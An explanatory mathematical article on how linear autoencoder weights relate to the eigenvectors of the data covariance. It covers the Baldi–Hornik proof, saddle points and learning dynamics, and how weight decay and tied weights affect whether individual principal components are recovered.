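# Linear autoencoder weights and the eigenvectors of the data covariance, and what nonlinear hidden units change

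## Autoencoders, covariance and principal components

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its hidden layer has fewer units than there are input values, so the network must compress the input to reproduce it well. Engineers use autoencoders to compress data and to extract features for other tasks. In the simplest kind, each unit computes only a weighted sum, and the best possible compression is the one that principal component analysis (PCA) produces. PCA is a statistical method that goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933.

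PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the data, a table of how the inputs vary together, and finds its eigenvectors, which are directions in the input space. How the weights of a trained autoencoder or other network relate to those eigenvectors depends on whether the hidden units are linear and on what counts as a match between weights and eigenvectors.

### The network and its error

The input is a vector x with d entries. The encoder, a matrix W1, turns x into k hidden values, with k smaller than d. The decoder, a matrix W2, turns the hidden values into a reconstruction of x, which also has d entries. Row i of W1 holds the weights into hidden unit i, and column i of W2 holds the weights out of it. Each of these weight vectors has d entries, like x, so one can compare it with a direction in the data.

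Most neural networks also pass each hidden value through an activation function, a fixed curve such as the hyperbolic tangent. Such a curve is close to a straight line over some range of inputs, called its linear regime. A linear autoencoder has no activation function, so its reconstruction is W2W1x. Every reconstruction is a linear combination of the k columns of W2, so all reconstructions lie in one k-dimensional subspace. This is also true with nonlinear hidden units, provided the decoder is still linear.

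Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − W2W1x‖², averaged over the examples. With tied weights, the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so there is only one matrix to learn. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds a penalty to this error proportional to the sum of all squared weights.

### Covariance and eigenvectors

Suppose for now that every input coordinate has mean zero over the n examples. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over those examples. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of coordinates i and j, and its diagonal holds the variances. The scaling varies between papers. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016), a standard review, divides the sum by n − 1, while *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) uses the sum itself. Changing the scaling multiplies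 every eigenvalue by the same factor and doesn't change the eigenvectors.

An eigenvector u of a matrix Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, so Σu = λu, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If two inputs each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The data vary most along (1, 1), the direction in which the two inputs rise and fall together. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it always has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so none is negative.

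The example used throughout has three inputs, two hidden units, and the diagonal covariance matrix Σ = diag(4, 1, 0.25). The eight points (±2, ±1, ±0.5), taking every combination of signs, have exactly this covariance. Its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This simplifies the arithmetic without losing generality, because rotating the data rotates the eigenvectors and the best weights in the same way.

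### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to it, and so on. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. In the example, with v = (a, b, c), this is 4a² + b² + 0.25c². Since a² + b² + c² = 1, this is a weighted average of the three eigenvalues, so it is at most 4 and equals 4 only along the first axis. A direction halfway between the first two axes has variance 2.5. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) gives the same argument for any covariance matrix by writing v in the coordinates of the eigenvectors. The eigenvectors, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, are the principal directions.

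Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate the method with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first principal direction accounts for 78.8% of the total variance. Its nine entries all have the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width. A two-dimensional plot of the data along these directions therefore keeps over 95% of the variance.

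The k leading eigenvectors span the principal subspace. PCA compresses a point by projecting it onto this subspace. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the point is the squared length of its projection plus the squared error, so keeping as much variance as possible also minimizes the error. The remaining error, called the PCA error, is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. In the example, PCA keeps the first two coordinates and drops the third, so its error is 0.25 out of a total variance of 5.25. Keeping the first and third coordinates would give an error of 1, and keeping the last two would give an error of 4. The next section proves that no linear autoencoder with two hidden units can have an error below 0.25, whether or not it computes a projection.

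The covariance matrix does not determine its eigenvectors uniquely. If u is an eigenvector then so is −u, and software may return either. More seriously, when two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so no particular pair is special. The eigengap, the difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, measures how far the data are from this case. In the example the gaps are 3 and 0.75.

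### Bias terms and the mean

Real data seldom have mean zero, and real networks usually have bias terms, constants that each layer adds to its output. In a linear autoencoder these two complications cancel. With a bias b1 in the hidden layer and b2 at the output, the reconstruction is

W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = W2W1x + b, where b = W2b1 + b2.

Only the combined vector b affects the error. For fixed weights, the best b is the average of what the weights leave unexplained. If μ is the mean of the data, that average is

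b = μ − W2W1μ.

Substituting this value into the error turns x − W2W1x − b into (x − μ) − W2W1(x − μ), which is the error of a network without biases on mean-centered data. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, derive the equivalence this way and credit it to Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp (1988). The argument still holds with weight decay as long as the penalty excludes the biases. In practice, Baldi suggests either subtracting the mean beforehand or adding a unit with a fixed value.

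Suppose we add 3 to the third input of every point in the example, so that the mean becomes (0, 0, 3). With a bias, the network learns b = (0, 0, 3) and its error stays at 0.25. Without a bias, the error depends on the average of xxᵀ over the shifted data, which is diag(4, 1, 9.25). The two leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the third axis and the first, so the best network drops the second input. Its error rises to 1 because it uses one of its two hidden units to carry a constant. Adding 3 to the first input instead does not raise the error, because the best plane already contains the mean and the best b is zero.

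If the network had no biases and the data were not centred, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are therefore the wrong ones to compare with its weights.

### The singular value decomposition

Weight matrices are usually neither square nor symmetric, so they generally lack the perpendicular eigenvectors that a covariance matrix has. The singular value decomposition (SVD) instead writes any matrix as a sum of simple maps. Each map measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a non-negative number called the singular value, and sends it out along an output direction. The input directions, called right singular vectors, are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions, called left singular vectors. By convention, the singular values are listed from largest to smallest.

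The SVD of the data and the SVD of the weights are easy to confuse. If the centred examples are the columns of a matrix, its left singular vectors are the eigenvectors of Σ, and its squared singular values divided by n are the eigenvalues. For the eight example points, the squared singular values are 32, 8 and 2, so the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 0.25. The decoder's left singular vectors and the encoder's right singular vectors lie in the input space, so either set can be compared with the eigenvectors of Σ.

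### Overlap between two directions

The overlap of two directions a and b is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, |aᵀb| / (‖a‖‖b‖). It runs from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for directions on the same line. The absolute value is taken because the sign of a direction is arbitrary. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap to score how well a method recovers a direction hidden in the data.

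Whether an overlap is high depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a random direction has an average overlap of 0.5 with any fixed one. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions the typical overlap by chance is about 1/28, or 0.04. Comparing whole subspaces requires other measures, which a later section describes.

### Three meanings of "alignment"

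When researchers say that weights "align" with the eigenvectors, they can mean any of three things. Subspace alignment means that the columns of W2 span the principal subspace. Singular-vector alignment means that the singular vectors of a weight matrix equal the leading eigenvectors. Unit alignment means that each hidden unit's own weight vector is an eigenvector.

The following three networks reach the minimum error for the example, 0.25. In each, W2W1 keeps the first two inputs and deletes the third.

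| Network | Decoder columns | Encoder rows | Decoder's left singular vectors | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0) | (0.85, 0.53, 0) and (−0.53, 0.85, 0) | subspace only |
| B | (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) | (¼, ½, 0) and (¼, −½, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | subspace and singular vectors |
| C | (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (½, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | subspace, singular vectors and units |

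The differences don't affect the error, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the hidden values. The two hidden values are uncorrelated in C, as principal components are, but have a correlation of −0.95 in A. Deleting the second hidden unit from C gives an error of 1.25, the lowest possible for a linear network with one hidden unit. Deleting it from A gives an error of 16.25, three times worse than a network that outputs only zeros.

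Subspace alignment has the strongest evidence, since Baldi's paper proves it for linear autoencoders, along with the absence of misleading local minima. The paper also explains why nobody had noticed the connection in earlier simulations. Any invertible mixing of the hidden units leaves the error unchanged if the decoder undoes it, so ordinary training should end at a random-looking mixture in which the units contribute evenly. Network A is a small example of this.

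Minimizing reconstruction error is not enough to align the decoder's singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the data covariance. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, trained a linear autoencoder with 16 hidden units on the 60,000 MNIST training images. The decoder's columns did not resemble the leading eigenvectors, but its left singular vectors nearly equaled them, except that seven had the opposite sign. Plaut had used weight decay, and Kunin and colleagues proved that this penalty produces the match. When they trained on MNIST without it, the singular vectors no longer agreed with the eigenvectors.

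Unit alignment is the most demanding of the three, and ordinary weight decay does not produce it. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* that penalizing each hidden unit with a different strength does. In their MNIST runs with 20 hidden units, they measured distance to the principal subspace and to the individual eigenvectors separately. Plain gradient descent with momentum was slow to reach the individual eigenvectors, even though the reconstruction error fell quickly.

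With a single hidden unit, the three meanings of alignment coincide, since a one-dimensional subspace contains only one direction. Conde Mendes and colleagues show that, for their linear baseline with one hidden unit and tied weights, the weight vector at the minimum is a leading eigenvector. Such a result is exact, but it cannot show which of the three alignments would hold in a network with two or more hidden units.

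## The proof that a linear autoencoder finds the principal subspace

PCA compresses the three-input example to two numbers per point with an error of 0.25. Proving that a linear autoencoder reaches the same result requires showing that the network can represent the best solution and that training leads to it. Eckart and Young's 1936 paper gives a lower bound on the error. The harder part is showing that gradient descent, which lowers the error in small steps, cannot settle in a local minimum worse than the best solution. Baldi and Hornik proved this in 1989.

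### The best approximation of rank k

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A linear autoencoder passes every input through k hidden values, so its overall map W = W2W1 has rank at most k. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the n centred examples. The reconstructions are the columns of WX, which also has rank at most k, and the total squared error is the sum of the squared entries of X − WX. Minimizing this error is therefore a problem of approximating X with a matrix of rank at most k.

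Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, solved this problem for psychologists, who had tables of many people's scores on many tests and a theory that a few underlying factors explained the scores. The closest matrix of rank r to such a table is found by taking the table's singular value decomposition, keeping the r largest singular values and setting the rest to zero. The squared distance between the two matrices is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The closest matrix is unique unless the smallest singular value kept equals the largest one discarded.

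Their proof takes a best approximation B to a matrix A and rotates the singular vectors of B by a tiny amount. Because B minimizes the error, the rotation cannot change the error to first order. This requires ABᵀ and BᵀA to be symmetric, which means that A and B have singular vectors in common. The squared error then reduces to the sum of (sᵢ − mᵢ)², where sᵢ and mᵢ are the singular values of A and B. Only r of the mᵢ can be non-zero, so the error is smallest when those r values equal the r largest sᵢ.

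The squared singular values of the data matrix X are n times the eigenvalues of Σ. The average error of a linear autoencoder therefore cannot fall below the sum of the d − k smallest eigenvalues, which is the PCA error.

There is also a shorter proof for autoencoders. All reconstructions lie in some k-dimensional subspace, and for a given subspace the error is smallest when the network projects each point onto it. Let pᵢ be the squared length of the projection of the eigenvector uᵢ onto that subspace. Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k. The projection keeps a variance of λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λ_d p_d, so the best subspace has pᵢ = 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and 0 for the others. In the example, k = 2 and the variance kept is 4p₁ + p₂ + 0.25p₃, which is at most 5 out of a total of 5.25.

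If λk > λk+1, no other choice of the pᵢ is optimal, so the subspace must be the principal subspace. If Σ is also invertible, the examples span the whole input space, so W must equal the projection onto the principal subspace.

### Many weights for one map

The theorem fixes W, but a network stores W2 and W1, and its hidden units can be mixed as long as the decoder undoes the mixing. In symbols, W2C and C⁻¹W1 have the same product as W2 and W1 for any invertible k × k matrix C. If Uk is the matrix whose columns are the k leading eigenvectors, the optimal networks are therefore

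W2 = UkC and W1 = C⁻¹Ukᵀ,

with one network for every invertible C.

Suppose an encoder has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and its decoder has columns (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). An input (x1, x2, x3) produces the hidden values x1 + x2 and x2. The decoder outputs (x1 + x2)(1, 0, 0) + x2(−1, 1, 0), which is (x1, x2, 0). The network reaches the optimal error of 0.25, but its first encoder row has an overlap of only 0.71 with each of the top two eigenvectors, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

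The mismatch can be much larger. If the first encoder row is (1, 10, 0) and the second decoder column is (−10, 1, 0), the error is still 0.25, but the overlap between that row and the top eigenvector drops to 0.10. The decoder column of the same hidden unit is (1, 0, 0), which is the top eigenvector. Someone looking for eigenvectors in the weights of single units can therefore reach opposite conclusions by examining the two layers of the same optimal network.

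The matrix C has k² free entries, so the optimal networks form a k²-dimensional surface in the space of weights. Plaut trained a network with 784 inputs and 16 hidden units, for which this surface has 256 dimensions in a space of 25,088 weights. The next section covers weight decay and other changes to the training problem that remove some or all of this freedom.

Unit alignment is the special case in which C is the identity. Baldi and Hornik point out that the first hidden unit's weights are then the vector that Erkki Oja derived in 1982 for a single linear neuron, using a form of Hebbian learning. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the activities at its two ends rise together.

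### Every critical point of the error

The bound leaves open whether training reaches it. Gradient descent comes to rest where the slope of the error is zero in every direction, at a critical point, so the proof has to find all of those. The slopes with respect to the two layers vanish when

W2ᵀ(W − I)Σ = 0 and (W − I)ΣW1ᵀ = 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The derivation below follows the streamlined version that Baldi and Lu (2011), in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders*, gave of the 1989 proof.

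If Σ is invertible, it cancels from the encoder's equation, leaving W2ᵀ(W − I) = 0. The error x − Wx is therefore perpendicular to every column of the decoder. Since Wx is a combination of those columns, W must be the orthogonal projection P onto the space they span. This holds at every critical point, including those that don't minimize the error.

This step involves the data only through the requirement that Σ be invertible. Given a decoder with independent columns, the best encoder is (W2ᵀW2)⁻¹W2ᵀ, a formula without Σ in it. The covariance enters through the decoder's equation. Multiplying that equation on the right by W2ᵀ and writing P for W gives

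PΣP = ΣP.

The left side is symmetric, so the right side must be too, which means that ΣP = PΣ. In the eigenvector basis, Σ is diagonal, and the (i, j) entry of this equation becomes (λᵢ − λⱼ)Pᵢⱼ = 0. If the eigenvalues are all different, every off-diagonal entry of P is zero. A diagonal projection has only ones and zeros on its diagonal, so P keeps some of the eigenvectors of Σ and maps the rest to zero.

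Let I now stand for the set of eigenvectors that P keeps, and let U_I be the matrix that has them as columns. If all k hidden units are in use, the critical points are exactly the networks

W2 = U_I C and W1 = C⁻¹U_Iᵀ,

for any set I of k eigenvectors and any invertible C. The error at such a point is the sum of the eigenvalues left out.

In the example, the three ways of keeping two eigenvectors give errors of 0.25, 1 and 4, as already computed for PCA. At other critical points, the network keeps only one eigenvector or none, even though it has two hidden units. The number of choices grows quickly with network size. With 784 inputs and 16 hidden units, there are about 10³³ sets of 16 eigenvectors, and only one of them is the principal set.

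Baldi and Lu turn the two equations into a training method that uses no gradients. It alternates between solving for the best decoder given the encoder and the best encoder given the decoder. They prove that this converges to a critical point where both matrices have full rank if the starting weights are random. They also tried a variant that re-solves only the encoder and sets the decoder to its transpose. This variant does not converge in general, because its updates never use the covariance.

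### Why all but one are saddles

A saddle point is a critical point from which the error falls in some directions and rises in others. To show that a wrong set I gives a saddle, suppose that it contains uᵢ but leaves out uⱼ, which has a larger eigenvalue. Tilt uᵢ toward uⱼ by an angle θ in both layers, and leave everything else alone. The network is still a projection onto a k-dimensional subspace. The variance along the tilted direction is λᵢcos²θ + λⱼsin²θ, so the error falls by

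(λⱼ − λᵢ)sin²θ.

This is positive for any tilt, however small, so the starting point is not a local minimum. With the decoder fixed, the error is a bowl-shaped function of the encoder, so some change to the encoder raises it and the starting point is not a local maximum either. At the saddle that keeps the first and third axes, tilting the third axis toward the second gives an error of 1 − 0.75sin²θ, which falls steadily from 1 to 0.25 over a quarter turn.

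The argument fails only when no eigenvector outside I has a larger eigenvalue than one inside it, which means I contains the top k eigenvectors. A network with a spare hidden unit can reduce its error more simply, by giving that unit a small weight t along a missing eigenvector u in both layers. The error along u then drops from λ to λ(1 − t²)².

Kunin and colleagues counted the independent downhill directions at every critical point. There is one for each pair made up of a kept eigenvector and a left-out eigenvector with a larger eigenvalue. A network that keeps only r eigenvectors has a further (k − r)(d − r). For the running example, the formula gives these counts:

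| Eigenvectors kept | Error | Downhill directions |
|---|---|---|
| first and second | 0.25 | 0 |
| first and third | 1 | 1 |
| first | 1.25 | 2 |
| second and third | 4 | 2 |
| second | 4.25 | 3 |
| third | 5 | 4 |
| none | 5.25 | 6 |

Saddles with lower error have fewer directions of escape. Baldi had already noted this in *Linear Learning*, a follow-up to the 1989 paper, and warned that the saddles with the lowest error are the hardest to escape. He left the question of how much this matters in practice to simulation. The 1989 paper treated it as a fairly minor problem because the usual way of training computes the gradient from one or a few examples at a time. Such a gradient differs from the true one, so a network is unlikely to stay at a saddle.

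The error is still not a convex function of the weights, and Baldi and Lu correct the misconception that it is. A convex function is no higher midway between two minima than at the minima. If W2 and W1 are optimal weights, so are −W2 and −W1, because the signs cancel in the product. Midway between these two networks all the weights are zero, and the error is 5.25, which is higher than at the minima.

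### Where the assumptions matter

The proof assumes that Σ is invertible and has distinct eigenvalues. Baldi and Hornik regard both assumptions as mild, since a little noise in the data is enough to satisfy them. The assumptions matter more when comparing weights with eigenvectors than when the only goal is a low error.

The network has more than one best subspace when the smallest eigenvalue it keeps equals the largest one it discards. For Σ = diag(4, 1, 1) and two hidden units, every plane that contains the first axis gives an error of 1, so two training runs can end with different but equally good subspaces. If the tie is only among the kept eigenvalues, as in diag(4, 4, 0.25), the best subspace is still unique.

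If Σ is not invertible, some direction in the input space has no variance, and the encoder's weights along that direction are arbitrary. Suppose the third input in the example is always zero. An encoder row (1, 0, 5) then works as well as (1, 0, 0), although its overlap with the top eigenvector is only 0.20. Image data often have this problem, because pixels near the border may be blank in every picture. The weights from such a pixel to the hidden units receive no gradient, so without weight decay they keep their random starting values. For the proof, Baldi and Lu propose restricting the problem to the subspace that the examples span, which is also sensible before measuring any overlap.

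A singular Σ is a more serious problem when the weights are tied. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that tied networks can then have local minima that are not global. Take data that vary only along the first of two axes, with variance 4, and a single hidden unit with tied weights w = (0, 1.5). The unit's output is always zero, so the error is 4. Changing w to (ε, 1.5) multiplies the error by (1 − ε²)² + 2.25ε², which is greater than 1 for every nonzero ε. The network is stuck because the weight on the second axis is so large that any response to the data adds more error along that axis than it removes along the first. With w = (0, 1) it would escape, since the factor would be (1 − ε²)² + ε², which is below 1 for small nonzero ε. The threshold is a squared length of 2, so the problem comes from large starting weights. Untying the weights removes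 it in this example because the decoder can grow along the first axis faster than the encoder does, which reduces the error.

In *Linear Learning*, Baldi conjectured that local minima may also arise when two or more layers have missing connections. Such a network can't compute every matrix of rank at most k, so the theorem doesn't apply.

A linear network with layers of 10, 5, 3, 5 and 10 units has the same best map as one with layers of 10, 3 and 10, since the narrowest layer limits the rank. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) lists the result that every critical point of a deep linear network is either a global minimum or a saddle. These saddles can be flatter than those of a network with one hidden layer. With three weight matrices, the product is third order in the weights near zero, so the error has no downward curvature at the origin. According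 to *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026), there is still no formula like the one with U_I and C for all the critical weight matrices of a deep network.

### The order in which the network learns the directions

The individual eigenvalues determine which principal directions the autoencoder keeps and how fast it learns them, even though the minimum doesn't distinguish one kept direction from another. Their effect on speed is easiest to see by training on half the squared error with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small.

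Choose a start with three properties. The weights are small. They are aligned, meaning that the singular vectors of both layers are eigenvectors of Σ. And they are balanced, meaning that the two layers have equal strength along each eigenvector. Such a start has the form

W1 = R D Ukᵀ and W2 = Uk D Rᵀ,

where D is diagonal with small positive entries and R is any rotation of the hidden units. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, let c be the strength of the encoder and e the strength of the decoder. The network passes on a fraction a = ce of the input along that direction. The gradient equations then separate into one pair for each eigenvector:

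dc/dt = λ(1 − a)e and de/dt = λ(1 − a)c.

If c and e start equal they stay equal, so a = c² and

da/dt = 2λa(1 − a).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it fills its habitat. Growth is slow at first because each layer learns in proportion to the strength of the other, and both are weak. It stops at a = 1, when the network reproduces that direction perfectly. Starting from a₀, the network reaches the half-way point a = 0.5 at time

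t = ln((1 − a₀)/a₀) / 2λ.

For a₀ = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.9. Taken alone, an eigenvector gets half-way at about 0.86 if its eigenvalue is 4, about 3.5 if it is 1, and about 13.8 if it is 0.25.

A network with two hidden units can keep only two of these directions. If its starting weights lie along the first two, its error falls from 5.24 to a plateau near 1.25, the error of the saddle that keeps only the first eigenvector, and then falls again to 0.25. If they lie exactly along the second and third, the network converges to the saddle with error 4 and stays there. Any trace of the first eigenvector in the starting weights would eventually grow and replace one of the others. Kunin and colleagues write that gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a global minimum from any start, but this start is one of the rare exceptions.

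Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out these dynamics for a more general task, in which a linear network learns to map inputs to separate targets. Their inputs are whitened, so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength s in the correlation between inputs and targets. The network's own strength u along that mode obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u) in suitable units of time, so s determines both the speed of learning and the final value of u. In an autoencoder, the eigenvalue affects only the speed, since the strength along every direction the network learns ends at 1. Whitened inputs would be useless for an autoencoder because all the eigenvalues would be equal. However, an appendix extends the solution to inputs whose principal directions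 coincide with the input directions of the task, which is always the case for autoencoders.

The exact solution assumes that the modes use perpendicular directions in the space of hidden values, so they don't compete, and that there are no more active modes than hidden units. To test how much these assumptions matter, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. The formula matched the simulated learning curves well, apart from some delay caused by competition between modes.

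Depth changes how the network learns, even though the map is linear. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) compares the two-layer network with a single matrix W trained on the same task. Starting from zero, the single matrix learns each direction as 1 − e^(−λt), with no slow start. In the running example, when each model has half learned the first direction, the single matrix has learned 16% of the second and the two-layer network 0.6%. The paper proves that as the starting weights shrink toward zero, with time rescaled to match, the two-layer network's learning curves turn into steps. Between the k-th step and the next, the network's map is the best one of rank k, so a network with a wide hidden layer passes through PCA with one component, then two, then three.

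The theorem also covers ordinary gradient descent if the step size is small enough relative to the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.25, its conditions allow a step size of up to 0.125. If the second eigenvalue were 3.9, the limit would be about 0.003. In an experiment on synthetic data with 20 inputs and five underlying factors, the two-layer autoencoder's learning curve was close to a staircase, unlike the single matrix's.

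These results depend on assumptions about the starting weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists balanced weights and non-overlapping modes among the conditions for the modes to separate, and *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that ordinary random Gaussian weights are not balanced. This matters little when the starting weights are small. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the singular vectors align first, while the weights are still tiny, and that the singular values then grow one after another. If the starting weights have size ρ, the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to log(1/ρ) and moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on ρ.

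Larger starting weights can change the order in which directions appear during training. If the second eigenvector in the example begins at a = 0.2 and the first at 0.001, the second reaches half-way at time 0.69, ahead of the first. The order is therefore evidence about the eigenvalues only if the weights began small.

Even then, the order belongs to the map W and may be hard to see in the units. Suppose that the two hidden units of the example start as an even mixture, with R a rotation by 45°, and that a₀ = 0.001 for both eigenvectors. Both encoder rows then have the same overlap with the top eigenvector at every moment:

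| Time | a, first eigenvector | a, second eigenvector | Error | Overlap of each encoder row with the top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.24 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

At time 1.5, both units look like detectors for the top eigenvector. Once the network is optimal, neither does. The units share both directions equally, and their hidden values have the same variance, 2.5. According to Baldi and Hornik, this even sharing hid the link to PCA in early simulations.

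## What makes a linear autoencoder recover individual eigenvectors

Mixing a linear autoencoder's hidden units doesn't change the reconstruction error if the decoder undoes the mixing, so individual eigenvectors appear in the weights only if something else in the training selects them. Ordinary weight decay is enough to make the eigenvectors the singular vectors of each layer. Matching each hidden unit to its own eigenvector requires more, such as a different penalty for each unit or a training rule that puts the units in a fixed order.

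### A theorem with a missing condition

At the minimum error, the decoder's left singular vectors need not be the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, although Plaut first presented it as a theorem that they are. The proof assumed that the eigenvectors of W2W1 were unique. But at the minimum, W2W1 is the projection onto the principal subspace, and its eigenvalue 1 occurs k times, so every direction in the subspace is an eigenvector. Network A from the first section is a counterexample, since its decoder's singular vectors have an overlap of only 0.85 with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

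Plaut's experiments nevertheless agreed with the theorem. Besides the MNIST run, Plaut trained a network with 36 hidden units on 11,788 color photographs of birds, each with 196,608 input values. The decoder's singular vectors gave coordinates that were almost uncorrelated and sorted by variance, as principal components are. The match surprised Kunin and colleagues, who traced it to weight decay in Plaut's code. Plaut's paper mentions weight decay only in passing, as beneficial to training.

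Plaut withdrew the theorem after corresponding with them, and the revised paper calls the statement a hypothesis. The hypothesis is still about the minimum of the plain reconstruction error, so network A is a counterexample to it too.

### Why weight decay works

Let α be the strength of the weight decay, and write ‖W‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Training now minimizes

average of ‖x − W2W1x‖² + α(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²).

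The penalty removes most of the freedom to mix hidden units. If a hidden unit's encoder and decoder weight vectors both have length 1, multiplying the decoder column by c and dividing the encoder row by c leaves the error unchanged, but the penalty becomes α(c² + 1/c²), which is smallest at c = 1. With several units, the only mixings that leave the penalty unchanged for every network are rotations and reflections.

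Kunin and colleagues proved more than this: at every critical point, including the saddles, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. Write W for W2W1 and M for (I − W)Σ. The slopes vanish when

W2ᵀM = αW1 and MW1ᵀ = αW2.

Multiplying the second equation on the right by W2ᵀ gives

ΣWᵀ − WΣWᵀ = αW2W2ᵀ.

Two of these three terms are symmetric, so ΣWᵀ is symmetric too and equals its transpose, WΣ. Hence M = Σ − WΣ is symmetric. It also has no negative eigenvalues, because the same equation lets us write it as

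M = (I − W)Σ(I − W)ᵀ + αW2W2ᵀ,

and neither term on the right has any. Transposing the second slope equation gives W1M = αW2ᵀ. Subtracting this from the first leaves

(W1 − W2ᵀ)(M + αI) = 0.

All eigenvalues of M + αI are at least α, so the matrix is invertible and W1 = W2ᵀ.

The rest resembles the proof without weight decay. W is now symmetric and commutes with Σ, so if the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, W is diagonal in the eigenvector basis. Let wᵢ be its entry for the eigenvector uᵢ. The second slope equation, multiplied by W2ᵀ as before, becomes (1 − wᵢ)λᵢwᵢ = αwᵢ. So either wᵢ = 0 or

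wᵢ = 1 − α/λᵢ.

The second option requires λᵢ > α, since W2W2ᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues. Keeping the direction lowers the total cost by (λᵢ − α)²/λᵢ, which increases with λᵢ, so the best network keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. If the k largest all exceed α, the optimal weights are

W2 = Uk(I − αΛ⁻¹)^½Rᵀ and W1 = W2ᵀ,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the k largest eigenvalues and R is any rotation or reflection of the hidden units. This expression is the singular value decomposition of W2. The singular values √(1 − α/λᵢ) are all different, so the left singular vectors must be the eigenvectors, up to sign.

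The running example has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.25 and two hidden units:

| Decay strength α | Singular values of the decoder | Factors applied to the first two inputs | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not fixed | 1 and 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 and 0.995 | 0.998 and 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 and 0.71 | 0.875 and 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 and 0 | 0.625 and 0 | 1.81 |

In theory, any positive α smaller than the k-th eigenvalue works, which here means any positive α below 1. In practice, a very small α leaves the singular values almost equal, so slight training errors can rotate the singular vectors a long way. A large α separates the singular values but shrinks the reconstruction. At α = 1.5 the second direction disappears, although the network has a hidden unit available for it.

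The decoder's singular values sᵢ also determine the eigenvalues, since λᵢ = α/(1 − sᵢ²). For example, if α = 0.5 and sᵢ² = 0.875, then λᵢ = 0.5/0.125 = 4. Kunin and colleagues therefore propose training with weight decay to compute PCA. The only decomposition this requires is that of the decoder, which is small because it has only k columns.

Probabilistic PCA, which Tipping and Bishop introduced in 1999, has a similar threshold. It models the data as a few hidden factors plus noise of equal variance in every direction, and it discards any direction whose eigenvalue is below the noise variance. Kunin and colleagues show that α plays the role of the noise variance, although the two methods shrink the remaining directions by different factors.

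Weight decay does not make each hidden unit match a single eigenvector. In a network with 16 hidden units, like Plaut's, it reduces the surface of optimal networks from 256 dimensions to 120, the number of independent rotations in a 16-dimensional space. Each unit's weights can still mix all 16 eigenvectors.

### Why tying the weights is not enough

Since weight decay makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, tying the weights might seem to do the same job. With one hidden unit it does. With more, the best tied network without weight decay satisfies W2W2ᵀ = P, where P is the projection onto the principal subspace, so

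W2 = UkRᵀ.

Because all k singular values equal 1, any set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the principal subspace is a valid set of left singular vectors. The set that software returns therefore does not identify the individual eigenvectors.

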